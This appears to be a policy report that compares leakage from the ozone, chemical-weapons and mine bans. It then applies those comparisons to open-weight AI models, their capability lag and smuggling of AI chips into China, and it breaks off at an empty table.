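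Ukraine has a military reason that does not depend on this law. Russia uses antipersonnel mines on a huge scale and is not bound by the ban. The deputy head of Ukraine's Humanitarian Demining Center told *Le Monde* that "[m]oral considerations have no place when defending oneself". Other members may sympathise, which would help explain their restraint. The campaign's researchers described the public reaction to these challenges to the treaty as relatively muted. In Human Rights Watch's *Landmines Action Needed to Reinforce Ban* (2025), Mark Hiznay, one of the survey's editors, called on governments to reject the attempted suspension loudly and clearly.

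### Five European governments leave

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the Mine Ban Treaty on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February. Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (2026) describes these as the most withdrawals from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. All 27 European Union members had belonged to the treaty, and 22 still do.

The Baltic and Polish defence ministers explained their decision in March 2025 by saying that the military threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown and that their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice" in using new weapons. Finland's prime minister said in April that his country faced no immediate military threat but should prepare for changes in its security. Finland's border with Russia is about 1,300 kilometres long, and mines are a cheap way to slow an attacker where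 troops are few.

The armed forces of several of these states had recently questioned the need for withdrawal or for the mines themselves. Latvia's commander, Leonīds Kalniņš, opposed withdrawal in January 2024, after a staff assessment. He argued that more modern weapons could achieve the same or greater effect, that mines were not effective against mechanised infantry, and that minefields needed constant watching. Estonia's commander told a parliamentary committee in December 2024 that the country could meet its military objectives without leaving. The Finnish Defence Forces wrote in 2022 that they did not see antipersonnel mines as a critical capability.

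Military advice may have changed for good reason, since Russian minefields helped stop Ukraine's 2023 offensive. But that offensive had failed before the Latvian and Estonian assessments, and Finland has not published the review it completed in March 2025, so outsiders cannot tell whether the generals changed their minds or the politicians overruled them. Norway also borders Russia and has stayed in the treaty.

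Tamar Gabelnick, who directs the campaign, believes the governments want to show their citizens they are doing something. She also asked how mines could protect anyone from drones, according to *Число жертв мин достигло максимума в мире за пять лет* (2026), an article by the Russian investigative outlet The Insider. Mines cannot stop drones, but in Ukraine both armies use drones to drop mines behind or between enemy positions.

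International disapproval did not change any of the five decisions to withdraw. At least 22 member states, the African Group of countries at the UN, the UN Secretary-General and the Red Cross expressed concern, 101 Nobel laureates signed a statement, and more than 80,000 people signed a petition. Earlier declarations of support were a poor guide to what governments would do. In October 2024 Finland joined its Nordic neighbours in reaffirming its commitment to the ban and urging every state to join, but less than six months later it announced that it would leave.

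Poland and Finland are preparing to produce mines. In March 2025 the press reported a Polish plan for one million. By November 2026 Poland intended to buy almost 15 million from domestic manufacturers, and production could start by the end of the year. Finland plans to begin making one million in 2028, and Lithuania has also said it will produce them. Polish officials have suggested exporting mines to allies, which would revive the legal trade that governments ended in the 1990s.

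### Casualties since 1999

People injured by mines are easier to count than mines in the ground, so the campaign's yearly casualty total has become the best-known measure of the problem. The figures for 1999 to 2023 are rounded because later editions revised some of them.

| Year | People killed or injured by mines and leftover explosives |
|---|---|
| 1999 | about 9,000 |
| 2013 | about 3,400 |
| 2016 | about 9,000 |
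| 2020 | about 7,100 |
| 2021 | about 5,500 |
| 2022 | about 4,700 |
| 2023 | about 5,800 |
| 2024 | 6,279 |
| 2025 | 6,929 |

Casualties fell by more than half between 1999 and 2013, then rose steeply with the wars in Afghanistan, Libya, Syria, Ukraine and Yemen. They dropped after 2016, rose in 2020, and have increased every year since 2022. Common Dreams (2025) gives a total of 165,724 for 1999 to 2024, or 6,374 a year on average. The 2025 figure is about 9 per cent higher than that. Researchers probably missed more victims in the early years, so the true fall between 1999 and 2013 may have been larger than the table shows.

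The casualty total is a poor measure of how well members obey the ban, because it includes victims of leftover shells, old mines and legally laid ones. In 2024 improvised and factory-made antipersonnel mines caused 3,617 casualties, or 58 per cent of the total. Unexploded shells, vehicle mines and other devices, some unidentified, caused the other 2,662. Myanmar and Syria, neither of which was a member, accounted for half of all casualties in 2025.

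Casualties can also rise without anyone laying a mine. Between 2024 and 2025, casualties worldwide rose by 650. Syria's rose by 587, from 1,015 to 1,602, which equals about 90 per cent of the worldwide increase. After Assad's government fell in December 2024, refugees went home and started to farm land that still held mines and unexploded shells. Recorded casualties in Myanmar fell by 138, so new mines there do not explain the worldwide increase, although The National partly attributes it to them. Almost all of the worldwide increase was in injuries, as deaths rose only from 1,945 to 1,955.

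Ukraine has had the most widespread mine use in decades, but researchers recorded only 275 casualties there in 2025, fewer than in Nigeria. Many civilians have fled the mined areas near the front, nobody can survey those areas during the fighting, and armies rarely publish how their soldiers were hurt.

Data collection alone can change the ranking of countries. In June 2026 the researchers' preliminary casualty figure for Myanmar was 745, less than half of Syria's. By November they had raised it to 1,891, which put Myanmar first. The casualty total can help decide where to send clearance teams and medical aid, but it would be a poor numerator for a leakage rate.

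### Stocks destroyed and producers remaining

The number of mines destroyed is a better measure of what the treaty has achieved. Members had destroyed over 55 million stockpiled antipersonnel mines by 2025, according to the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor. The treaty's own office puts the total at over 53 million (Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention, 2026). These counts rest largely on what governments report, but many states destroyed their mines in front of observers or journalists. Only Greece and Ukraine have missed their deadlines and still hold stocks. Greece, which was due to finish in 2008, began shipping its mines to Croatia for destruction in 2024, but the shipments paused the following year.

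The number of countries making mines has also fallen, from more than 50 before the ban. *Landmine Monitor 2025* lists 12 that still developed, produced or acquired them, or had not promised to stop, though only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea appeared to be active. The 2026 edition lists 15, according to Human Rights Watch, so the long decline has begun to reverse. Fifteen is about 30 per cent of the pre-ban total, but several of these countries may have made no mines for years.

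The Polish and Finnish orders would add about 16 million mines to the world's stocks, equal to 29 per cent of the number treaty members have destroyed since 1999. The mines would cause no casualties while in storage, so yearly casualties could fall while stocks grew.

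## The leakage rates compared

The number of mine-producing countries fell from more than 50 before the ban to 15, a leakage rate of about 30 per cent. That is several times the rate for secret CFC production, but the mine rate is based on countries and the CFC rate on tonnes, so comparing them cannot show which ban worked better. The table gives each main case with its own baseline.

| Case | Leakage | Baseline | Rate | Who found it, and how long it took | What reduced it |
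|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFC smuggling, 1995 | About 20,000 tonnes | Peak yearly CFC production, 1,074,000 tonnes | 1.9% | Customs officers and dealers, probably one to two years | Falling demand, prosecutions |
| The same smuggling | About 20,000 tonnes | Legal trade that year, perhaps 190,000 tonnes | 11%, or up to 25% on other estimates | As above | As above |
| Illegal CFC-11 in eastern China, 2013–18 | About 20,000 tonnes a year | Peak yearly CFC-11 production, 382,000 tonnes | 5% | Atmospheric scientists, five years | Exposure, factory closures |
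| Legal feedstock losses, 2024 | About 21,000 tonnes | Production in the same year, 596,000 tonnes | 3.6% | Scientists, by 2022, 28 years after the first estimate | Nothing so far |
| Weapons Syria kept after 2013 | Unknown | Declared stockpile, 1,300 tonnes | None | OPCW inspectors, who had doubts in 2014 and found munitions in 2026 | Fall of Assad's government |
| Syrian chemical attacks after joining the ban | About 300 | None | None | Investigators, from six months to over nine years per attack | Perhaps air strikes and the end of sieges |
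| Countries still making mines | 15 | More than 50 before the ban | Under 30% | Campaigners, in yearly surveys | Export bans, treaty membership |
| Members leaving the mine ban | 5 | 166 members in December 2025 | 3% | The governments announced it | Nothing so far |
| Improvised mines | Unknown | None | None | Researchers, mainly from casualties | Ceasefires, peace deals |

### The arithmetic

The production peaks come from *Annual Global Fluorocarbon Production*, a table that the industry research programme AFEAS compiled from manufacturers' reports. In 1988, the peak year, reporting companies made 375,986 tonnes of CFC-11, 421,002 of CFC-12, 247,444 of CFC-113 and 30,033 of two minor CFCs, or 1,074,465 tonnes altogether. The 20,000 tonnes smuggled in 1995 equal 1.9 per cent of that total, and the published range of 16,000 to 38,000 tonnes gives 1.5 to 3.5 per cent. The table omits companies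 that did not report, so the true peak was probably higher and the rates slightly lower.

Legal trade is a weaker baseline because estimates of smuggling rarely state the legal trade figure they use. EFCTC said 38,000 tonnes was 20 per cent of legal trade, which implies legal trade of 190,000 tonnes. 20,000 tonnes would be 11 per cent of that. Clark and Newman said 20,000 tonnes was over 12 per cent of world production of ozone-depleting gases, which implies production of less than 167,000 tonnes. If both are right, dealers legally traded more gas than factories made. They could have sold from stock or resold the same cylinders, but one of the percentages may be wrong.

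Clark and Newman also cite estimates that about 20 per cent of all the gas traded was illegal, which would equal 25 per cent of legal trade. GRID-Arendal's *Examples of ozone depleting substances (ODS) smuggling patterns* (2007) puts illegal trade at 12 to 20 per cent of global trade by 1996. That range may combine Clark and Newman's two percentages, although their 12 per cent is a share of production, not trade.

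The International Institute of Refrigeration put illegal trade in 2005 at 7,000 to 14,000 tonnes. That was only 0.7 to 1.3 per cent of the 1988 peak, but still 10 to 20 per cent of legal trade.

Researchers estimated 118,000 tonnes of illegal CFC-11 from 2013 to 2018, or about 19,700 tonnes a year. That is 5 per cent of peak production, which AFEAS puts at 382,050 tonnes in 1987. Using the round figure of 350,000 tonnes for the peak gave 6 per cent. The technology panel's estimate of 40,000 to 70,000 tonnes a year worldwide would make the rate 10 to 18 per cent.

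Reimann and colleagues used a loss rate of 3.6 per cent for most feedstock gases. Applying that rate to the 596,000 tonnes of nominally phased-out substances that parties reported making in 2024 gives a loss of about 21,000 tonnes, assuming nearly all of that production was feedstock.

Smugglers, secret factories and legal feedstock plants thus each account for roughly 20,000 tonnes a year, but their leakage rates are 1.9, 5 and 3.6 per cent respectively. The damage also differs, because feedstock losses go straight into the air, while most of the Chinese CFC-11 is still in foam.

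Syria declared and handed over 1,300 tonnes of chemical agent, 1.8 per cent of the 72,000 tonnes that all states have declared. This percentage is not a leakage rate, because the leakage is what Syria held back, and nobody knows that amount.

There is no leakage rate for improvised mines, because nobody counts how many of them armed groups lay and there is no legal production or trade to compare the number with. Improvised mines caused 22 per cent of the casualties recorded in 2025 from mines and leftover explosives of every kind and age (1,530 of 6,929), but that figure measures harm rather than leakage.

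The delays in the table do not match the strength of each treaty's formal checks. Wan and colleagues count 17 new arms control agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, the decade of the chemical weapons ban, and none in the 2000s. Yet inspectors took 12 years to find what Syria had kept, while scientists with no power to enter a factory detected the CFC-11 in five years. The inspectors had doubts within a year of Syria's accession but were slow to prove the concealment.

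### When a small share does most of the harm

CFC-11 does about the same damage per tonne wherever it escapes. Chipperfield and colleagues calculate that every million tonnes emitted delays the global ozone layer's return to its 1980 level by about three years. The unexpected emissions of 120,000 to 440,000 tonnes therefore delay it by 0.4 to 1.3 years. Because the delay is proportional to the amount emitted, the leakage rate of CFC-11 is a reasonable guide to the harm.

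For chemical weapons, the leakage rate is a very poor guide to harm. Syria declared less than 2 per cent of the world's declared agent, but its government caused most of the known deaths from chemical weapons since 1997, about 1,500. Russia declared about 40,000 tonnes, more than half the world total, and destroyed it under inspection. Thirteen tonnes of agent would fill more than 200 of the larger rockets used at Ghouta, yet it is only 0.02 per cent of all declared agent. A ban could therefore remove 99.98 per cent of the stock and still leave enough for an attack that kills over a thousand people.

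About three-quarters of the chemical weapons deaths in Syria (1,144 of 1,500) happened at Ghouta, before the government had joined the ban. The Syrian toll is therefore better evidence of how dangerous a small arsenal outside a treaty can be than of how much harm cheating by members has done.

Landmine casualties are also concentrated in a few places. Myanmar and Syria had half of the recorded victims in 2025, and neither was a member of the mine ban treaty. But one mine usually injures one or two people, so a small stock of mines can't kill a thousand people the way a few tonnes of sarin can.

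### What kept leakage low or high

Three treaties are too few to separate the effects of a cheap substitute, a small number of producers, a physical trace, a price gap, military need and a treaty's ability to bind the user. The best evidence comes from pairs of cases that differ in one of these factors but are alike in most other respects.

Sarin and chlorine in Syria are the closest comparison, because the government, war, treaty and inspectors were the same. Unlike chlorine, sarin needs special ingredients and is easy to trace. After 2013 the government gave up most of its sarin ingredients and used chlorine in most of its chemical attacks. This is good evidence that a ban holds better when the banned weapon has no everyday use and is easy to trace, although Syria may also have avoided sarin for fear of American air strikes.

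Price gaps encouraged illegal trade in CFCs. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *Illegal trade in refrigerants* argues that the treaty's staggered deadlines created the conditions for smuggling by guaranteeing a cheap supply. In 1997 CFCs sold on the American black market for more than six times their price in India or Mexico. Ending legal production everywhere in 2010 removed that supply, but foam makers in China still found illegal CFC-11 cheaper than the legal alternatives. Although substitutes existed in both periods, they reduced leakage only where they were cheap for users after counting the cost of converting old equipment.

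How useful a physical trace is depends on the kind of leakage. Most of the gas smuggled in the 1990s came from factories that could legally make it, and it would have reached the air whichever country used it. Air measurements could not have revealed that trade, so investigators had to work from cargo papers. Secret production after 2010 added gas that should not have existed, which air measurements could reveal.

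Because there were few producers, the World Bank could raise enough money to shut all seven Russian plants. But having few factories helps less if they do not check their customers. Clark and Newman found that one of Europe's largest remaining CFC plants, in the Netherlands, sold about 80 per cent of its output to local brokers. The gas was supposedly going to developing countries, but it was hard to trace. Mine production, by contrast, has shifted from factories in more than 50 countries to fewer factories and many small workshops, which outsiders can hardly count, let alone pay to close.

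Military need probably explains most of the difference between mines and CFCs. No government believed that its survival depended on CFCs, and the ozone treaty allowed small exemptions for users with a strong case, such as makers of asthma inhalers, who could still use CFC-12 until 2015. The mine ban lets countries keep a few mines for training but makes no exception for a country under invasion. Ukraine breached the ban during a war, and five other countries in the region left the treaty because they feared war.

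Whether a treaty can bind the user matters most for armed groups. The Chinese foam makers had not signed a treaty either, but their government had, and it closed some of the factories. Colombia's government could not enforce its ban on the guerrillas, and landmine casualties there fell mainly when the fighting did. Even a government that can enforce a ban must also be willing to follow it. Syria used chemical weapons after joining the Chemical Weapons Convention, and Russia was a member when its agents used a nerve agent in Salisbury.

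### A world without the Montreal Protocol

A low leakage rate does not prove that a treaty did much, because use might have fallen anyway. To estimate what would have happened without the ozone treaty, Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009), in *What would have happened to the ozone layer*, simulated unregulated production of ozone-depleting gases growing by 3 per cent a year from 1974. They compared this with simulations of the emissions expected under the treaty and of chlorine held at its 1960 level.

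In the unregulated world, 17 per cent of the ozone present in 1980 is gone by 2020 and 67 per cent by 2065. Severe loss over the poles lasts all year instead of only in spring. In the tropics, ozone in the lower stratosphere holds steady until about 2053 and then falls almost to zero within five years. Garcia (2012) describes the feedback behind this collapse. Ozone warms the air by absorbing sunlight, so losing it cools the air, and colder air favours the reactions that destroy ozone. By 2060 the ultraviolet light that causes sunburn has more than doubled in northern mid-latitude summers.

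The physics is fairly well supported, since a second, simpler model gave similar results. But the main model kept sea temperatures fixed, which left out the warming that the extra CFCs would have caused, and it did not simulate how the extra ultraviolet light would affect the lower atmosphere. The treaty's scientific panel estimates in its 2022 ozone assessment that compliance will avoid 0.5 to 1 °C of warming by mid-century. That estimate assumes growth of 3 to 3.5 per cent a year without compliance, which the panel calls an extreme scenario.

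The assumed growth rate of 3 per cent a year is the most doubtful assumption. It looks cautious beside the 12 to 17 per cent a year that Newman and colleagues give for CFC production before 1974, but production was slightly lower in 1987 than in 1974. According to AFEAS, combined production of CFC-11 and CFC-12 fell from 812,522 tonnes in 1974 to 599,482 in 1982, then rose to 806,776 in 1987. Growth of 3 per cent a year from 1974 would have brought it to about 1.19 million tonnes by 1987. The scenario therefore includes nearly 400,000 tonnes a year that the world had already avoided before the Montreal Protocol. But production grew by about 6 per cent a year between 1982 and 1987, twice the assumed rate.

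A more modest comparison uses the actual peak in ozone-depleting chemicals. In September 2026 the Antarctic ozone hole reached 10.5 million square miles, its largest extent in a decade, because of an unusually strong polar vortex. Paul Newman, who led the 2009 study, estimated that it would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger at the chemical levels of 2000, according to The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026). This difference of 10 to 19 per cent measures the recovery so far, not the damage that continued growth in these chemicals would have caused.

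Nobody has an equally good counterfactual for the other two treaties. The ozone model also relies on a guess about what people would have done, but that guess is a single growth rate that can be checked against past production, and the rest of the model is chemistry. Modelling a world without the mine ban would require predicting which wars start and what commanders choose to use. There is also no yearly count of mines laid, and the campaign's casualty figures begin only in 1999, the year the treaty took effect. Members have destroyed about 55 million mines. If armies would otherwise have laid one in a hundred of them, the treaty kept 550,000 out of the ground, and if one in ten, 5.5 million. There is no evidence in the record for choosing one number over the other. For chemical weapons, a single war accounts for most of the deaths, so any estimate would depend on what one government would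 have done.

### Did the bans matter, or had the things lost their use?

Sceptics can argue that governments ban what they no longer need, and that the treaties merely recorded a decline already under way. This is partly true of all three bans.

Consumers and some governments turned against CFCs well before the Montreal Protocol was signed in 1987. *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path* (Andersen, Rockström and colleagues) describes how two chemists warned in 1974 that CFCs could deplete the ozone layer and called for a boycott of CFC spray cans. Manufacturers were using substitutes before the United States, Canada, Sweden and others banned or restricted these products. By 1990, the companies reporting to AFEAS had cut CFC production by a third from its 1986 level, although the treaty only required industrial countries to hold production near that level.

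But the boycott did not lead to a lasting decline in CFC production. Andersen and colleagues explain that producers made up for lost spray-can sales by promoting new uses, such as CFC-113 in aerospace and electronics. Output of CFC-113 more than doubled between 1980 and 1988, which helped total CFC production reach its record. The law may also have contributed to the early cuts after 1987, since firms that expected stricter limits had a reason to switch before the deadline. The smuggling suggests that CFCs were still useful, because customers would not have paid black-market prices for a gas they no longer wanted. Most likely, better substitutes made the phase-out cheap, and the treaty made it happen in nearly every country and kept new uses from replacing the old ones.

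The objection is stronger for chemical weapons. In the nine years before the convention took effect, no government is known to have gassed people on the scale of Iraq's attacks in the 1980s, so large-scale use had stopped without it. Islamic State may have given up gas because small drones worked better. The convention added the destruction of stockpiles, which mattered most in Syria, where the government still found gas useful.

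The objection that mines had already lost their use has some support, since the United States stopped exporting them in 1992, before any treaty, and as late as 2024 commanders in Latvia and Estonia saw no need to leave the ban. The best test came when the military situation changed. Poland intends to buy almost 15 million mines, and it had to withdraw from the treaty before it could legally do so. The ban was therefore a real constraint on Poland, but one it could remove with six months' notice.

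## How far AI models and chips already escape restriction

CFC smugglers and mine makers had to ship or build every unit, but an open-weight model is a file of numbers that anyone can copy at almost no cost. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK AI Security Institute, explains that a developer who releases a model's weights (its parameters) permanently loses the ability to monitor users, improve safeguards or withdraw the model. A restriction adopted now would have to reach the copies people already hold as well as the companies that train new models.

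### The leading open-weight models

Chinese companies make most of the leading open-weight models, including Z.ai's GLM-5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash. Their main European rival is Mistral Large 4, a French model with about a trillion parameters. According to *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026), a Russian news report, Mistral claims its model outperforms all other open models on two programming tests. Mistral also warns that the safeguards on its online service do not apply to copies that customers run themselves.

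According to the same news report, the United States temporarily restricted the distribution of OpenAI and Anthropic models in June 2026, which raised demand for European AI that American export controls cannot cut off. Limits on the foam-blowing gas HCFC-141b may have similarly revived demand for CFC-11.

American companies are also adding open models. Amazon has released its first, and Nvidia is expanding its range, according to UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia to expand model lineup*. On OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models, Chinese laboratories recently supplied 75 per cent of the tokens (the word fragments that models process) and American ones 17 per cent. These figures do not separate open models from closed ones, and OpenRouter's customers are not typical users. American models had 81 per cent of app downloads in the third quarter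 of 2026.

On 1 September 2026 the top four models in a general ranking were closed and the next four were open, according to Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026). Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and supports open AI, also found that none of 16 notable open releases came with a full account of its training data. Outsiders can therefore copy and modify these models but cannot rebuild them from scratch. As with CFCs, there are few producers, but the copies of the models cannot be counted.

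Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, now hosts over three million, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Open source*, a news summary. Its download counts don't measure how many copies are in use, because people can pass a file on and one user can download it many times. A model's popularity is also a poor guide to what it can do. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) noted that some of the ten most downloaded text models were about 400 times larger than others.

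The hardware needed to run a model depends largely on its size. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 1,000 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. Nvidia's H100, a chip for AI data centres, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the model needs at least 13 of them, or 7 if each parameter is compressed to half a byte. These fit in one or two servers, which a company or university can buy or rent. Qwen3.8-27B, a popular model with 27 billion parameters, needs about 14 gigabytes when compressed and fits on a good gaming graphics card. *Open-weight models*, a list of findings from the research institute Epoch AI, includes a 2025 estimate that models small enough for such cards match the performance of the world's best within a year or less.

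### How far open models trail closed ones

Epoch AI measures how far the best open models lag behind the world's best models using its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it found the most recent date on which the world's best model was not clearly better than that day's best open model. The lag averaged four months, up from three months between January 2023 and October 2025.

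The result depends on how Epoch defines "clearly better". Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated them many times from random resamples of the test results. It counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the older model in at least 5 per cent of these recalculations. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 had a main score of 151.6 in April 2026, below the 153.5 that Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored in November 2025. It would still count as having caught up if it came out ahead in 5 per cent of the recalculations. If Epoch required the open model to have the higher main score, the average lag would be six months.

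The difference in scores also suggests a lag longer than four months. Open models trailed by 8 points on average, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out eight and a half months apart. Epoch thinks the true gap may be larger still, since closed laboratories do not release all their best models and open models tend to do worse on private tests, possibly because their developers optimise harder for the public ones.

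AISI tested only the skills needed for cyberattacks. Its first test had 70 short tasks, from ones a data analyst could attempt to ones for specialists with over ten years' experience, and each model had five tries at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models released in February, a lag of four months. The second test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier.

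AISI's overall estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag fits GLM-5.2 better than it fits DeepSeek's V4-Pro, the other open model it tested. V4-Pro lagged by five months on the short tasks, but in the simulated attack it did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and had not been the best even when it came out. AISI considers the simulations weaker evidence because it has only a few of them. They also have no human defenders, so success in them does not show that a model could break into a well-protected company.

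| Source | What was compared | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Many benchmarks combined | 4 months, or 6 under the stricter rule |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task a model can complete | 4.4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 on short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 in a simulated network attack | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 on cyber benchmarks | 6 to 7 months |

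Mozilla's estimate uses data from METR, a research group that measures the length of tasks a model can complete half the time, based on how long they take skilled humans. Mozilla found that this length doubled every 5.5 months for closed models and every 3.9 months for open ones. Open models' lag of 4.4 months is 0.8 of a closed-model doubling, so closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long (2 to the power of 0.8). If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months, but a few strong closed releases would be enough to break the trend.

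It is unclear whether the gap is closing. It has narrowed on AISI's tests, which put the lag at 6 to 10 months in 2025, but widened slightly on Epoch's general index. AISI did its study too early to tell whether open models would match the large jump in cyber skills that it saw in two closed models in April 2026. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models. According to The Decoder, AISI and CAISI later tested Kimi K3 together and found it better than GLM-5.2 but still far behind the leading American models.

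The number of months a model lags behind the best closed ones does not show how much harm it can do. In October 2026 Epoch reported that GLM-5.3, which was six to seven months behind, had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. Open models are also cheap to run. AISI estimated that one attempt at the simulated network attack cost about $85 with the closed models it compared, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These results cover only cyberattacks, not other dangerous skills such as help with chemical or biological weapons.

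### Smuggled chips

No ban covers open-weight models, but the United States has restricted exports of the chips used to train and run them. It began controlling sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the controls a year later. In April 2025 it also required licences for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the rules, but it lifted that restriction in July.

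Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the most detailed estimate of the smuggling. It combines two calculations to estimate that, by the end of 2025, smugglers had brought chips into China with the total computing power of 660,000 H100s. The 90 per cent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The first starts from the roughly 282,000 H100-equivalents that prosecutors or journalists say left the legal supply chain. Epoch assumes that some of these never reached China and that investigators find only about a quarter of all smuggling. In a simplified version, if half of the alleged chips arrived and investigators found a quarter of the trade, the total would be 564,000, close to Epoch's central figure of 530,000. With a detection rate of 10 per cent, the total would be 1.4 million, and with 80 per cent it would be 176,000. The detection rate is a guess, informed partly by research on tax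 evasion and corporate fraud.

The second calculation multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, Epoch assumed 38 to 150 sellers with 204 to 12,000 chips each. The geometric means of these ranges are about 75 sellers and 1,560 chips, which gives roughly 118,000 chips. Epoch assumes that these sellers handle about 82 per cent of smuggled chips, which raises the total to 144,000. For 2024 and 2025 together, its full model gives 700,000 H100-equivalents.

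Other estimates are similar but not independent. CNAS (2025) estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. It also found 132 advertisements for restricted chips on three Chinese websites, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, but it called these data patchy and probably unreliable. Epoch's second calculation draws on the CNAS model. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, started from the CNAS figure to estimate 452,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025. An error in the CNAS model could therefore affect all three estimates.

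The measured growth in chip smuggling also depends on the unit used. By Epoch's estimates, the number of smuggled chips rose by about two-thirds between 2024 and 2025, from 169,000 to 280,000. Their total computing power tripled, from 159,000 to 480,000 H100-equivalents, because smugglers switched to newer chips.

### Smuggling compared with total chip output

As with CFCs, chip leakage is small compared with world output but large compared with legal supply in the restricted market. Manufacturers sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide from 2022 to 2025, according to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (May 2026). Epoch's figures imply that China obtained about 1.2 million legally or made them itself.

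| Baseline | Size, H100-equivalents | Leakage rate (central estimate) | Leakage rate (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI chips sold, 2022–2025 | 20 million | 3% | 1.5–8% |
| China's legal and domestic supply | 1.2 million | 55% | 24–133% |

Epoch AI's central estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, about a third of the country's total computing power and roughly as much as xAI had at the time. Smuggled chips may become a smaller share of world output even if smuggling continues. Epoch estimates that the computing power of new chips sold has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of one type of chip, three times the estimated total smuggled through 2025.

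China's own factories cannot yet replace these imports. Epoch AI expects Huawei, which makes AI chips in China, to produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. This keeps demand for smuggled chips high, and resale prices can be 1.5 to 2 times what the server maker charged. The markup is much smaller than it was on CFCs in the 1990s, but a single order can be worth over $100 million. Reselling restricted chips is also legal inside China.

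### Prosecutions and missing chips

Two cases account for 89 per cent of the computing power in Epoch's list of alleged diversions. In the larger one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips to a front company that sent servers on to China. The indictment specifies only $510 million worth that reached China, in April and May 2025, but suggests that at least half of the $2.5 billion did.

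The other large case involves Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at its sites. The 50,000 missing chips may have gone to China, but this rests on reporting by Bloomberg, not an indictment. Epoch's model includes the possibility that none did.

Smaller prosecutions in 2025 involved hundreds or a few thousand chips. One against the company Hao Global ended in a plea deal covering 1,776 H100s believed to have reached China. Epoch's total excludes destinations other than China, but *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) also reports smuggling to Russia.

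China recorded importing $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded exporting only $0.6 billion of servers to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, though countries' trade records often disagree for innocent reasons. A United Nations study of the CFC trade in 2004 made the same kind of comparison. C4ADS (2026), a research group that traces illicit networks through public records, found cases of diverted chips in six months of government documents and considers its count almost certainly too low.

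### Computing rented abroad

A Chinese company can also use restricted chips without importing them. American rules generally let Chinese customers rent computing power in other countries, unless they are on a sanctions list or use it for a forbidden purpose. About 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were available to rent, almost 14 times Epoch's central estimate for smuggling. Chinese companies could in principle rent this capacity, but much of it serves other customers.

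The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of data, intending to train models on Nvidia chips there and take the models home. The Malaysian government was checking the report (Fortune 2025). According to Tom's Hardware, the Chinese company had earlier rented through a subsidiary in Singapore, until the Malaysian data centre asked it to register locally to avoid scrutiny.

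Renting chips resembles the ozone treaty's feedstock exemption, because the rules allow it and it could be larger than the illegal trade. The finished model is far easier to move than the chips that trained it. Export controls on chips can slow a company that has to train its model abroad, but they do not stop it from bringing the model back.

### Theft, imitation and falling costs

Someone who steals the weights of a closed model gets the trained model without paying to train it. The theft leaves the original in place, so the developer may not notice, and the thief can run the model without its safeguards. Unlike a published model, a stolen one may stay with a single government or company.

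A developer can also train a model on another model's answers, a method called distillation. This costs far less than finding good training examples from scratch, but it copies only what appears in the answers. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 does much worse on hard cyber tasks than the leading American models. If those models refuse most requests for attack code, an imitator would learn little about it from their answers. That explanation is plausible, but no one can tell from test scores alone what a developer trained its model on.

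The computation needed to train a model to a given capability is falling, even without theft or copying. Epoch's data show that OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10²⁵ calculations to train GPT-4, which scored 126 on Epoch's index in March 2023. DeepSeek-V3.2 took about 4.2 × 10²⁴, a fifth as many, and scored 146 in December 2025. These training figures are estimates, but a sizeable error would not close the gap.

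This means that a small number of smuggled chips can be enough to train a strong model. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and a training run might use a third of that. At this rate, about 1,500 H100s could do the calculations behind DeepSeek-V3.2 in 100 days. The Hao Global case involved 1,776. A real developer would need more for experiments and failed runs, but as with Syria's sarin, the amount needed could still be too small to affect the leakage rate much.

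### What outsiders can observe

| Route | Who can observe it | How |
|---|---|---|
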